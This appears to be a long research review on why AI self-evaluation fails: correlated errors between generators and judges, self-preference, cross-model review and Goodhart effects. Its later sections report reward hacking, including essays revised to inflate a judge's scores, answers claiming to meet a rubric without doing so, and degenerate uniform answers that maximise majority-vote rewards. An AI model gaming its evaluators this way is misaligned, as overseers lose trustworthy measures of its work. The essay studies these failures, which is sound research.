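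Knight and Leveson's strongest point against their critics is that the later UCLA experiment counted identical faults. They could find no evidence that anyone had tested whether its programs failed independently. In their own programs, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code had caused failures on the same inputs. A vote among programs can therefore fail even when the programmers make different mistakes about the same difficult input. A NASA-led project with 20 programs and about 921,000 inputs also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

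The criticism about scale and student programmers is still partly valid, and Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other programs. They also did not claim that extra versions are useless. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that diversity can be expected to add some reliability over a single version, but no agreement on how much.

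Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, seem to fail more independently. One research group spent about three years generating random C programs, compiling each with several compilers, and comparing the results. The group reported about 300 bugs but never saw two independent compilers produce the same wrong result. This is probably because the bugs lay deep in the stage that makes code run faster, where each compiler represents the program in its own way. In the anti-missile program, more of the difficulty probably lay in the requirements, which every programmer had to interpret. However, the group didn't test some rarely used parts of C, and its comparison couldn't detect a mistake that every compiler made.

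This suggests looking at what two systems share when they handle a difficult case. Two compilers share a language definition but few internal mechanisms, whereas a model that reviews its own work uses the same instruction and the same mechanisms that produced it.

### Judging a choice by the evidence behind it

So far we have treated an evaluator as either catching a mistake or missing it, but it usually has some degree of confidence, and it also knows what the generator chose. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) models this in people, who can press the wrong button in an experiment and know at once that they have made a mistake.

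The truth *d* is either −1 or 1, say dots on a screen moving left or right. An "actor" receives a signal *X*_act and answers "right" if it is above zero and "left" otherwise. A "rater" receives a signal *X*_conf and judges how likely it is that the actor's answer, *a*, is correct. The actor and rater may be two people or two processes in one brain. Each signal is the truth plus normally distributed noise:

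*X*_act = *d* + noise with standard deviation σ_act
*X*_conf = *d* + noise with standard deviation σ_conf

The correlation between the two noises is ρ. If ρ is 0, the actor and rater are misled independently. If ρ is 1 and the signals are equally noisy, they receive the same evidence. The rater's confidence is

*z* = P(*a* = *d* | *X*_conf, *a*)

Suppose that the rater has exactly the actor's evidence, a single number *x* with noise σ, and that left and right are equally common. By Bayes' rule,

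P(*d* = 1 | *x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*x*/σ²))

This is above one half exactly when *x* is above zero, which is when the actor answers "right". The same holds in reverse for "left". So the rater's confidence in the actor's answer can never fall below 50%. Any evidence strong enough to convince the rater that the answer was wrong would already have changed the answer. For example, suppose σ = 1 and the dots move left, but noise produces a signal of 1.5. The actor wrongly answers "right", and the rater is 95% confident that this is correct.

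This kind of rater is still somewhat useful. If the signal had been 0.05, its confidence would have been only about 52%, and a well-designed system might pass such a case to a person. But the rater can only flag uncertain choices, so it gives no warning when the evidence is strong and misleading.

The rater can recognise errors once its signal differs from the actor's. The table shows how many choices the rater considers more likely wrong than right. It follows from Fleming and Daw's equations with both standard deviations set to 1, which means the actor gets about 841 of every 1,000 decisions right and 159 wrong.

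| Correlation ρ | Wrong choices flagged (of 159) | Right choices flagged (of 841) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 54 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the rater's signal is as accurate as the actor's. The rows differ only in how often the same noise misleads both. A developer who tested the rater alone, on questions with known answers, would measure the same accuracy in all four rows.

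Even the independent rater misses 69 of the 159 errors, because it rightly treats the actor's choice as evidence. The actor is right 84% of the time, so the rater should overrule it only if its own signal is strong enough. How much the rater should trust the actor depends on the correlation between their signals, and Fleming and Daw show that a rater with mistaken beliefs about this correlation can be systematically over- or underconfident. If the actor and rater both receive the same signal of 0.5, the correct confidence is 73%. A rater that believes the actor reached its answer independently will count the same evidence twice and arrive at 94%. A person who treats a model's approval of its own answer as a second opinion makes the same mistake.

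These figures describe an ideal rater, and a real one may do worse. But ρ can be below 1 even when the rater and actor share a brain or a set of weights. In another version of Fleming and Daw's model, evidence continues to arrive after the choice, so the rater knows everything the actor knew and more. Its confidence in the choice can then fall below 50%. A model may similarly gain evidence by redoing a calculation with a different method, and it certainly does by running its program and reading the error message.

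Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, measures how much a rater contributes in bits, the standard unit of information. Let *r* record whether the actor was right and *c* the rater's stated confidence. The measure, meta-I, is the uncertainty about *r* that the rating removes:

meta-I = H(*r*) − H(*r* | *c*)

Entropy (H) measures uncertainty, and is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. In Dayan's simulation, the rater receives a noisy copy of the actor's signal and a signal of its own. The actor is right 69% of the time, which leaves 0.89 bits of uncertainty about whether any particular answer is right. A rater with the same evidence as the actor removes about 0.05 bits of that. A rater with a noisy copy and a weak signal of its own removes 0.1 bits, and one with a strong signal of its own removes 0.62. A rater that knows nothing about the particular case can be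 perfectly calibrated by reporting a 69% chance that the answer is right every time, but it removes no uncertainty, like a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day.

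## How often do language models miss their own errors, and why?

Much of the doubt about self-correction goes back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), in which Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then correct it. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), summarising the result in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, say that the models struggled to repair their own reasoning and often scored lower after trying, at least when the request for criticism contained no helpful hints. The models tested were those of 2023, so the result may not hold for later ones.

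Later results are more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets and averaged the results over several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Self-Refine's rounds of comment and rewriting raised accuracy from 86% to 92% on school maths and from 75% to 82% on competition maths. Reflexion lowered accuracy on school maths from 86% to 68% when the model had only its own notes, but raised it to 90% when the model could use external tools. The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Self-Refine raised accuracy from 19% to 41%. That gain is hard to interpret because the starting score was below the 25% or so expected from guessing, as GPQA questions normally have four options. Some of the improvement may have come from fixing answers in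 the wrong format.

Asking the models to reason step by step, with no review, also raised accuracy on school maths to 92%. It did worse than Self-Refine on the other datasets, so extra thinking doesn't explain all of the gains. DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model, stayed close to its original accuracy on most tasks whatever they added. QwQ, a smaller reasoning model, improved on most of them.

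Developers can use averages like these to see whether a procedure helped, but not why the remaining errors were missed. A model may have the knowledge to recognise an error and fail to use it. Or the evaluator may be so similar to the generator that it accepts the error as correct. A different prompt might fix the first problem, while the second calls for a different evaluator or new evidence.

### The same error from the user and from the model

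*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) isolates a model's failure to use knowledge it has by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and Tsui writes "The answer is 3" into the model's own reply and lets the model continue. The two versions differ only in the markers showing whose turn it is. In Tsui's example, the model corrected the user's error, but when the error was in its own reply, it ended its turn without a correction.

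Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer. Suppose a model recovers from 80 errors out of 100 when they come from the user, but from only 28 when they appear in its own reply. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. This is a narrower use of the term than usual, since it counts only errors that the model can demonstrably correct in another setting.

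The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, none of them trained to reason at length. The test questions included trivial sums, school maths problems with errors planted by GPT-4.1, and harder problems with mistakes that language models had made themselves. The rate was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, both commercial models.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without a long reasoning phase, recovered from under 5% of the errors in its own reply when that phase was off. It recovered from 79% with "Wait" and 89% with the reasoning phase on, so it must already have had most of the knowledge it needed. "Wait" hints that there is an error without showing where it is, and it also prevents the model from ending its turn. Every answer in the benchmark contains an error, so these figures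 don't measure how often the same prompt might lead a model to abandon a right answer.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that developers use to fine-tune models. People who write example answers usually leave out their false starts. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in several fine-tuning datasets. The median example contained none in the ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large datasets written by reasoning models. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76%. Over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with maths, yet the model improved on maths problems, so it had probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new maths.

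Tsui also studied activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it reads text, in two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Tsui recorded the activations at the end of each error, once with the error in the user's turn and once in the model's, and took the average difference. Subtracting this difference while a model processed an error in its own reply made it correct more errors, whereas a random change of the same size generally did not. This also worked on datasets other than the one used to compute the difference. But "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work in a different way.

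The design is limited because the speaker and the position of the error change together. When the user makes the error, the model has to begin a new reply, but when the error is in its own reply, it can simply stop. Tsui therefore makes claims about conversational role, not about whether models recognise their own authorship.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Most of the errors in the experiment were ones that the tested model hadn't made, so the 64.5% figure doesn't measure the share of their own errors that models miss in ordinary use. A model is presumably more likely to recognise a mistake it would never have made than one that was plausible enough for it to write.

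For this reason, Tsui also collected errors that models had made by themselves and left uncorrected, in maths and in factual answers. The formula doesn't work for these errors because the collection includes only those the model didn't fix. The model's accuracy after its own errors is therefore zero by construction, and the blind spot would always be 100%. Tsui instead showed each error to the model as if the user had made it, and the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them.

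At least that share, then, were errors the model knew enough to catch but didn't. The remaining 90% or so are ambiguous. The account-deletion script, for example, compared dates as text. A model that has never learned why that goes wrong will approve the script whoever wrote it. But a model that has learned this may also approve a stranger's script, because nothing prompts it to think about date formats. Tsui's test gives the same result in both cases, so the true share of errors that models could have caught may be much higher than 10.8% or close to it.

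Silver and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion from a similar experiment. They had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens (fragments of text) of a solution. Another model then altered a detail, for instance by turning a multiplication into a division, and the original model continued as though it had written the altered text. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5 instead. Llama 3.3 70B worked out an overtime rate of $15, then, without being asked to check, pointed out that the problem gave 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12. The results for five of the models on school maths problems are below.

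| Model | Correct without a planted error | Correct after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |

Silver and colleagues stress that even models not specially trained to reason sometimes recover, which they say earlier research had underestimated. The two studies are compatible, since a blind spot of 64.5% still allows many successful corrections. They also agree about models that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek R1, one such model, lost only 7 points, and Tsui found little or no blind spot in models of this kind.

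All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the smallest did worst. Failure to use available knowledge is therefore probably a much smaller problem in today's leading models, most of which reason at length before they answer. But Silver and colleagues warn that their planted errors may have been easy to spot, because the models would not have written anything like them. A model might therefore recover from nearly all the planted errors and still miss most of its own.

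### What an evaluator adds

Even an evaluator that uses everything it has learned may share the generator's mistakes. Measuring the cost of this takes some care, because an evaluator can be accurate and still be nearly useless. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, propose a measure called verifier gain, a version of the generation-verification gap for evaluators that simply accept or reject. They imagine a system that keeps producing answers until the evaluator accepts one. In the long run, the share of these accepted answers that are right equals the evaluator's precision, so

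verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

where the solver is the generator. If its accuracy before any checking is *p*, and the evaluator accepts a share *a* of right answers and a share *e* of wrong ones, then

precision = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*e*)

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right, and the evaluator accepts 95% of the right ones (665). If it also accepts half of the 300 wrong answers (150), its precision is 665/815, or 0.82, a gain of 12 percentage points over the generator's 70% accuracy. If it accepts 90% of the wrong answers (270), its precision is 665/935, or 0.71, a gain of only 1 point. This second evaluator gives the correct verdict on 695 of the 1,000 answers, five fewer than an evaluator that approved everything.

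Lu and colleagues checked the measure on 144 pairs of generators and evaluators, letting each generator try up to ten times per problem. The predicted gains tracked the actual improvements closely. They then applied the measure across a study of 37 models and nine benchmarks, including school maths, science questions and sudoku. Each evaluator judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. (A family here is a series such as Llama 3, with the same developer and similar training.)

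Gains were smallest when models judged themselves, and generally largest when they judged models from other families. Models that were more accurate at solving problems tended to accept more of their own wrong answers, and they did not gain more from checking their own work. Lu and colleagues also found that an evaluator accepted more of a generator's wrong answers when the two models' written solutions were more similar, both within families and across them. This is the pattern the theory of coincident failure would predict.

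Training in reasoning strengthened the pattern. It raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 35 percentage points, but afterwards they accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from judging their own answers. They also became much better at judging answers from other model families.

Models may gain little from self-checking partly because they already checked their work while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. When a model has already checked its work, a second check can catch only the errors that the first one missed, so the model's first answers may already contain most of the benefit of checking.

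The comparison across families may also exaggerate the value of a different evaluator. Verifier gain can't exceed the generator's error rate, so weak generators leave more room for it. When a strong model judges other families, many of the answers come from weaker models. Its own answers contain fewer and presumably subtler mistakes. The study also covers only open models from 2025 or earlier, with up to 72 billion parameters. Its finding about similarity is worth taking seriously, but the advantage could be much larger or smaller for two frontier models of equal strength.

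### Approving one's own mistakes

Self-preference is an evaluator's tendency to judge its own output more favourably than other models' output. It could arise because the evaluator rates a familiar style more highly, or because it repeats its original mistake when it considers the same problem. Demonstrating either cause requires ruling out simpler explanations, since some evaluators approve nearly everything and some generators make mistakes that would fool anyone.

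In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, such as which side of the body shows an abnormality. They collected wrong answers from six models and had each model judge all of them in a new session, with no indication of which model had written each answer. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The researchers then used a statistical model to separate the effect of judging one's own errors from how lenient each model was in general and how persuasive each model's errors were in general.

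All six evaluators were more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors from other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. For example, if an evaluator accepted 60% of other models' errors, it would accept 78% of its own at the lowest ratio and 93% at the highest.

A further test suggests that repeated mistakes are a large part of the cause. Jin and colleagues asked the models to answer the questions again without seeing their earlier answers. In 79.0% of cases where the earlier answer was wrong, the new one was the same or compatible with it. A model that misreads which side of an X-ray a shadow is on will probably misread it again, so it can approve its first answer without being biased towards its own work. The errors also persisted when the verdicts were used as feedback. After five rounds of judging and revising, between 67% and 96% of initially wrong answers, depending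 on the dataset, were still wrong and had the evaluator's approval. Under 6% had been corrected.

The same model could do better with a narrower question. Jin and colleagues had it produce a rival answer, then reduced the disagreement between the two answers to one visible detail, such as which side a shadow is on. In a new session, the model looked for that detail without seeing either answer, and its observation decided the verdict. This withdrew 23.9% of false acceptances, but also 12.1% of correct ones. Although most false acceptances remained, the model can evidently extract more from an image than it does when asked whether an answer is right.

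These results come from small open models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and medical images are unusually hard for them. On general images, the false acceptance rate was 22 to 34 points lower. All six models show the own-error effect, so it is convincing for these models, but its size may differ in larger models or on text.

The best evidence about stronger models comes from proofs. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to recent problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and similar competitions. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, and 29 models then graded the same steps. Weaker evaluators marked almost every step correct. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, was close to useless here, though it had done reasonably well at finding the first error on an older, easier benchmark.

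Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both had the most trouble finding errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's difficulty with its own work may reflect subtler mistakes rather than self-preference. All three models, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, found Claude's errors the easiest to catch. With only three models generating solutions, it is difficult to separate an evaluator's bias towards its own work from the difficulty of particular errors. Jin and colleagues needed their larger design to separate the two.

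Pandit and colleagues also report that verifying was easier than solving. For nearly every problem, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. This is evidence in favour of self-checking, but a model can achieve it while missing most of its errors. Suppose 60% of a model's steps are right. If it marks every step as correct, it agrees with the mathematicians on that 60%, so its two scores are equal. To score higher on verifying, it only needs to flag more wrong steps than right ones.

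More thinking also helped. When the open model gpt-oss-120B moved from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting, its score for judging steps rose from 61 to 75 out of 100. This score combines the model's success on right steps with its success on wrong ones and penalises an imbalance. Pandit and colleagues also tried a majority vote among up to 16 quick checks by a smaller version of the model, but this barely improved on a single check. They suggest that a proof has to be checked step by step, so many quick checks can't replace a careful one. The vote could also have made little difference because the quick checks kept missing the same errors.

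Omissions are hard for almost any evaluator to catch because nothing in the text looks wrong. In one of the proofs, Gemini stated a general claim but proved it for only one value, and an evaluator from another company accepted the step. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found a similar weakness in people. They gave each of 800 participants one explanation for a moral judgement about an image and asked whether the explanation contained a factual or logical error. Participants flagged 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. Models given the same task were also much worse at detecting omissions.

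### Bringing in a different model

If similarity is part of the problem, a developer might have another company's model do the review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares reviews by the same model with reviews by other companies' models, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the material and planted the errors. It then reviewed the material in new sessions, as did GPT-5.4 and two versions of Gemini 2.5.

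Song measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of errors that both found by the number that at least one found. Two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. Because different models found somewhat different errors, a second review added more when a different model did it. Two reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors between them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85.

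That still leaves 65 errors that neither model found. In this comparison, Claude alone found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If they had missed errors independently, they would have jointly missed about 54:

150 × (1 − 56/150) × (1 − 64/150) ≈ 54

The two models come from different companies, yet they missed the same errors more often than chance would predict. GPT-5.4 may also have helped because it was a good reviewer rather than because it was different. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

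Song's study uses more recent models than most of this research, but it should be read cautiously. It has a single author, who used an automatic matcher based on locations and keywords to decide whether a review had found an error. Song excluded one set of Claude's reviews because their origin was uncertain and couldn't verify the rest against the raw output. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the comparison above uses only the best run. Claude also planted the errors deliberately, so the study doesn't measure how often it misses errors it makes by accident.

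*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) reports more favorable results for evaluators from the same company as the model they check. GPT-4o-mini wrote database queries for 800 questions and got 45% right. Several models then estimated the chance that each query was correct. Richardson scored them by how often they would rate a randomly chosen correct query above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

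GPT-4o-mini scored 0.724 when judging its own queries, better than any method based on how often it repeated the same query. GPT-4o, a larger model from the same company, scored 0.770, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from a different company, scored 0.776. The closeness of those last two scores may be partly due to how they were obtained. Richardson calculated the OpenAI models' scores from the probabilities they assigned to "yes" and "no", whereas Claude had to state a number. An OpenAI judge that also had to state a number scored only 0.709.

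Combining GPT-4o and Claude gave 0.822, which was clearly better than using either alone. Their scores were only moderately correlated (0.43). GPT-4o-mini gained much less from revising its own queries. One round raised accuracy from 45.1% to 46.8%, and the model then reported at least 90% confidence in 99% of the results. Its separate verdicts were informative, but its confidence in its own revisions was almost no help in deciding which queries to run.

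Checking with a second company's model may help less as models improve. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. As Song reports, when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more highly correlated errors, even when they came from different providers. Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable. Training in reasoning makes models more likely to use what they know, which reduces one cause of missed errors. But if mistakes are becoming more alike, the other cause is growing, because a larger share of the remaining errors are ones that other companies' models also make.

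In autumn 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch found that the errors of newer systems overlap a great deal. Their paper, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two "decision models", which choose among fixed answers and report a confidence but write no text, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The test used about 5,000 judgements that people had also made, such as how well an essay met a criterion. When one of the decision models, Jev, was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The researchers had expected systems designed so differently to err in different places, but Decider is less different than it seems, since Perplexity made it by fine-tuning a language model.

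This overlap limits how much a developer can gain by passing uncertain cases from one system to another. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this with the best possible thresholds for passing a case on, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated the errors.

Errors here are departures from the human ratings, and some may reflect a different standard rather than a failure to notice something. On six of the seven sets of graded judgements, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention. If so, adding another model that reads the same criteria would produce more agreement without bringing the ratings closer to the people's.

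## What happens when a system is optimised against its own judgement?

An evaluator can be accurate enough to check single answers and still be unreliable when a system searches for whatever scores highest. The search might involve picking the highest-scoring of many outputs, revising one output until its score rises, or training a model on the scores. Each method will find both good outputs and outputs that the evaluator overrates, because both get high scores.

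This is an instance of Goodhart's law. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, which says that a measure stops measuring well once people treat it as their goal. The paper's example is an agent that learned to get a high score in a racing videogame without ever completing the course.

### Selecting the evaluator's mistakes

Suppose that an output's score is its true quality plus an error. Both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of σ and is independent of quality. A system produces 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so

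winner's expected score = 2.51 × √(1 + σ²)
winner's expected quality = 2.51 / √(1 + σ²)

| Error's standard deviation | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

A randomly chosen output has an expected quality of 0, so selection helps even in the last row. But the noisiest evaluator's winner has the highest score and the lowest quality, so a developer who saw only the winning scores would prefer that evaluator. Testing it on random outputs would not reveal a bias either, because its errors average out to zero until someone selects for high scores. Choosing from more outputs widens the gap between score and quality. When σ = 2, increasing the number of outputs to 10,000 raises the winner's quality from 1.12 to 1.72 and its score from 5.61 to 8.61.

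More search can make things worse if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Formally, the chance of an error larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

e^(*tx*) × P(error > *x*) → ∞ for every *t* > 0

*Catastrophic Goodhart* explains that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme. If a score is normally distributed quality plus heavy-tailed error, a very high score nearly always comes from an extreme error. Suppose the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed distribution in which half the values lie between −1 and 1. The better-scoring of two outputs then has an expected quality of 0.24, but the best-scoring of 100 has an expected quality of only about 0.06, and this falls towards zero as the number of outputs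 grows. An evaluator that scores most text sensibly but wildly overrates one rare phrase could behave similarly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also describes cases where the errors are mild enough for optimisation to produce good results.

In these examples the outputs don't depend on the evaluator. A generator that receives the evaluator's comments can revise its output towards what the evaluator overrates, so it may need far fewer attempts to find an output the evaluator misjudges.

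### One model as author and judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gave the first clear demonstration of this with human raters. Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Researchers had mostly studied it in training, but in this paper the model's weights never changed.

The experiment began with 23 college application essays by human writers. One model acted as both judge and author, under different prompts. As judge, it scored an essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score, and suggested improvements. As author, it rewrote the essay using the scores and comments. This continued for five rounds. Pan and colleagues also varied whether each role could see one or three earlier rounds. The four combinations produced 92 series of essays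 each for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Three people then scored each essay using the same criteria, and nobody saw two versions from the same series. The researchers also had the model score each essay in a separate session, without the earlier drafts and comments.

GPT-3.5, the judge inside the revision loop, gave the original essays scores similar to those from human raters. Over successive rounds, it scored the revisions much higher than people did, and in the last round the human scores fell while its scores stayed high. Grammar and punctuation was the only area where both sets of scores kept rising. On the other criteria, human scores levelled off after one round or later declined.

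One of the published series shows how this can happen. A student wrote about learning to lead a choral speaking team and ended with a joke about finishing in the top three. GPT-3.5's first revision mostly reworded the essay, yet the judge raised its score for detail from 5 to 8. The judge then asked for deeper reflection. GPT-3.5 followed the joke with two sentences about how the experience had shaped the student's leadership style, and the score for depth went from 7 to 9. In the next round, GPT-3.5 returned the text unchanged, and the judge lowered its score for detail from 9 to 7.

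When author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human scores, and diverged more with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a single model exploits the same shortcuts in both roles, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the judge in the separate session was also the same model and its scores stayed close to the human ones. Perhaps a judge that can see its own advice rewards the author for following it. The experiment never paired two different models, so it can't show how much a different judge would reduce the divergence.

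GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but by less, and the human scores for its essays rose in the later rounds. This may mean more capable models are less susceptible, though two models are weak evidence for a trend.

Later work has found similar behaviour in other settings, usually without a full set of human ratings. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an optimiser rewrote another system's prompt to raise the scores a judge gave to that system's explanations. The judge put a lot of weight on certain keywords, so the optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of them. The researchers had tuned the judge itself until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a small set of cases, in effect selecting it for its score on that set. On the full set, it agreed only 51.9% of the time.

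*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a cruder exploit in a model trained with a judge that scored answers against a rubric. As training went on, the model's answers increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when a required derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge could still score those answers highly. Scores fell when the researchers instructed the judge to ignore such claims and quote the text that met each criterion.

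To detect this kind of failure during training, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A criterion counts as met only if all three agree that it is. The panel uses the same rubric as the training judge, so any difference comes from the judges. The paper treats the panel as a stronger reference but not as the truth, which is wise because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

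### Training on the majority answer

When a model is trained on its own judgements, a mistaken judgement changes the model that will make the next one. Self-rewarding language models, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, use this loop deliberately. One model writes several responses to each prompt, scores them, and trains on the resulting preferences before the next round. Constitutional AI is a similar method that uses written principles to guide the judgements.

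Maths allows a simpler version, in which the model doesn't have to judge anything explicitly. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each problem 32 times. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise. After each training step, the updated model's most common answers determined the rewards for the next problems.

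At its best, this roughly doubled the model's accuracy on contest problems it hadn't trained on. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as training with an answer key. With the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem, which made the vote unanimous and the reward as high as possible. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a similar case in which a model's reasoning was correct but its final answer was "0", the answer its attempts had converged on.

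Rewarding confidence instead of agreement leads to other shortcuts. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four rewards for teaching a small model to program, each based on how sure the model was of its own text. With one of them, the model solved 16.6% of problems after 30 steps, briefly beating the 15.4% that a model trained on real test results reached after 100 steps. But all four rewards stopped helping. By step 100 the models' answers had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, apparently because the models were more confident in short answers. The model trained on test results still wrote about 5,300 tokens.

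The underlying process is easiest to see for one problem. Suppose a fraction *p* of the model's attempts give the majority answer. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) derive the most that one round of training can raise this fraction:

*p*′ = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*), with *m* = e^(1/β)

The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its previous behaviour. Each round can multiply the odds of the majority answer by up to *m*, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose *m* is 2, and a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35% of the time. After three full rounds, it gives the wrong answer 84% of the time and the right one 9%. After ten, it almost never gives the right answer. Real training makes only part of this change in each round, but if the majority answer stays the same, the result is eventually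 the same.

This is the sharpening effect repeated over many rounds. The same researchers trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. Its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems, and on the other 22 it just became more confident.

### Why wrong labels can still help

Surprisingly, training on wrong answers sometimes makes a model better at other problems. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong and trained it on those answers. Its accuracy on two separate maths contests still went up.

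Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training problem pushes the model's weights slightly, and the algorithm adds up the pushes from a batch of problems. In their measurements, a problem's own push accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if it pushes in the same direction as other wrong labels. A hundred equal pushes in unrelated directions add up to about ten times the size of one push, while a hundred in the same direction add up to a hundred times its size. Correct labels do push in a shared direction, so in a large batch their combined push outweighs that of the wrong labels.

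To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted correct labels in two ways and measured how closely the resulting update matched the correct one, on a scale from −1 (opposite direction) to 1 (same direction). When they flipped about 30% of the labels at random, the score stayed at about 1. When they flipped a similar share using a rule based on response length, it fell to −0.13. Majority voting scored 0.997. A separate reward model, which had learned to prefer certain kinds of response, deviated slightly but measurably, with a score of 0.982.

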